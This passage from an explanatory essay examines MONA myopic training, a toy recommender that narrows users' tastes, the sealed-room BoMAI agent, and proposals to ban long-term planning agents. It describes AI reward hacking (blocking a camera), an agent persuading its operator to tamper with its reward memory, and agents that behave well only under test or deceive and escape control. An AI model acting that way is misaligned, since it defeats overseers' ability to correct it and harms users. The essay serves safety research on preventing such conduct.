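The ideal approval came from a policy trained with a penalty for the second box, so the designers had already identified the behaviour to avoid. Real overseers would often not know what to penalise. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. This suggests that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

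Heath tried replacing the ideal approval with something closer to what a developer might have. One model estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of a hack, and approval was the first probability minus the second. The agent didn't hack, but it rarely completed the task. Heath attributes this failure to training the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has learned so little might also be unable to block the camera, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

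### Choosing the horizon and the size of a step

Developers can choose a horizon between one step and the whole task, but the recommender example shows that this choice is delicate. Suppose the recommender looks a fixed number of rounds ahead, chooses an item, and then plans again. The table gives the shortest horizon at which it would choose a sensational item.

| What the user has already seen | Shortest horizon |
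|---|---|
| No sensational items in a row | 5 |
| One | 3 |
| Two | 2 |
| Three, so taste is already narrow | 1 |

With a horizon of three rounds, the recommender will deliberately complete the sequence if it shows one sensational item by chance, even though it would never deliberately start the sequence. With a horizon of one, it will narrow a user's taste only if all three items come up by chance. If it tries a sensational item at random in one round out of twenty, it would narrow the taste of about 125 users in a million in the first three rounds. It would then keep showing those users sensational items, because these items now get 0.8 clicks.

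Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can stumble on the start of a hack and then need fewer steps to finish it. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, and expect long, useful hacks to be hard to find by accident. But an agent that tries actions on millions of people will regularly stumble on hacks as short as the recommender's.

The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If the video service chose a week's films at once, the whole narrowing sequence would fit into one step, and MONA would not remove the incentive. Lindner told Filan that developers should use the largest step in which the system could not do catastrophic harm or set up a plan they couldn't recover from. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

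### What a short horizon leaves in place

Overseers can still reward a bad action directly. If the engineers overrate a sensational item by more than 0.1 clicks relative to an ordinary one, the recommender will show it. The resulting change in the user's taste would be accidental, since their approval would be just as high without it, but the user would be no better off.

MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as move 37, that looked like a mistake but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move because the overseer wouldn't approve of it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thought experts had taken this move seriously once they saw it. He gave the better example of some openings that look bad until about ten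 moves later. He proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur, which would directly measure what MONA gives up.

Lindner expects such training to reach well beyond human ability, because he can often recognise a good research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of. His argument relies on the disputed claim that evaluation is easier than generation. If that claim holds for research but not for influence over people, MONA will reduce performance less in research and offer less protection in a recommender system.

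A system may also have goals that didn't come from this stage of training. A language model starts with habits learned from human writing and earlier training, and these might lead it to pursue a long plan. MONA would not reward the plan, but it might not remove the tendency.

### An agent in a sealed room

Instead of shortening the horizon to one step, designers could let an agent plan freely within a period and prevent it from affecting the outside world until the period ends. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent of this kind called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence:

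1. An operator sits with the computer in a sealed room.
2. The agent displays text, and the operator types replies and gives rewards.
3. Pressing the button for the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn 0.
4. The door opens.

The agent maximises only the reward for the current episode. That reward is fixed before the operator can carry out anything the agent has suggested, so gaining power in the outside world wouldn't increase it.

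This argument assumes that the agent understands its situation correctly. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent might believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains. It could then try to persuade the operator to start a process outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits everything the agent has seen as well as the correct one does. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram without a dangerous incentive doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, and the same caveat applies to MONA's theorem.

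Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour world models that use little memory to simulate an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells receives an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, twenty extra cells reduce the weight to about a millionth. Simulating the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so models in which outside events affect the reward should start with less weight. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the real situation.

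Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. An extended version of the paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), expresses the hope that designers could adapt BoMAI's features once general intelligence becomes practical.

Because the operator is inside the room, the agent still has an incentive to influence the operator's beliefs by giving convincing answers, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues think people could deal with this by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. A sealed room would not help with the recommender, which can narrow the user's taste and profit from it within a single ten-item episode. The user would still have the narrower taste after leaving the room.

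### A ban on capable long-term planners

MONA and BoMAI protect people from a system only if its developers choose to use them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal this. It therefore proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

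If tests can't distinguish a safe agent from one that behaves well because it is being tested, regulators can't rely on them to decide which agents to permit. Banning the agents outright avoids that problem, but regulators would have to define which systems the ban covers. They could ask what horizon a developer used in training, though that is an imperfect guide to how far ahead the system plans. They would also have to decide how capable an agent must be for the ban to apply. The recommender would almost certainly remain legal, since it needs to look only five rounds ahead and poses no threat to human control. A narrow ban would leave many everyday harms to other laws, but widening it could forbid useful software.

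*Position* (2025) proposes a different criterion, the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. An inspector could probably count actions in a log more easily than work out how far ahead a neural network plans. But if two agents each took a hundred actions, the count would not distinguish one trained on the final result from one trained with MONA on an overseer's judgement of each action.

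Society would lose less from a ban on AI that plans far ahead if Barak and Edelman are right that people aided by short-term AI can keep up with such systems. If they are wrong, countries and companies that ignored the ban would gain an advantage, and enforcement would matter more.

### The commercial pull towards longer tasks

Companies have reasons to train agents on longer tasks. The video service, for instance, gets more clicks when its recommender optimises far enough ahead to narrow viewers' tastes. More generally, an agent trained with MONA can't be expected to earn more measured reward than one trained successfully on the whole task.

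Technical obstacles used to limit this kind of training. Lindner told Filan that when his team began its experiments, language-model agents often failed to try any reasonable strategy on longer tasks, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce. By mid-2025, he thought such training had become much easier because both models and training methods had improved. He also said that developers of reasoning models often give a reward only at the end, which is convenient when a program can check the answer.

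If an agent works for a day and an overseer judges it every hour, the developer needs 24 judgements instead of one. Lindner expects the extra judgements to cost more than MONA saves in computation. An automated overseer would be cheaper, but Heath's experiment is far from showing that one would work.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise developers to improve monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the agent keeps the behaviour that the monitor misses.

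This makes it hard to persuade developers to use MONA. A developer who can see a multi-step hack can often correct the reward instead, and one who can't will notice only that MONA scores lower. The programming experiment showed MONA's advantage because the researchers had separate tests that the agent couldn't influence. A software company might pay for such tests, since faulty programs would eventually drive customers away. The video service has less reason to check for hacks, because the user bears the loss.
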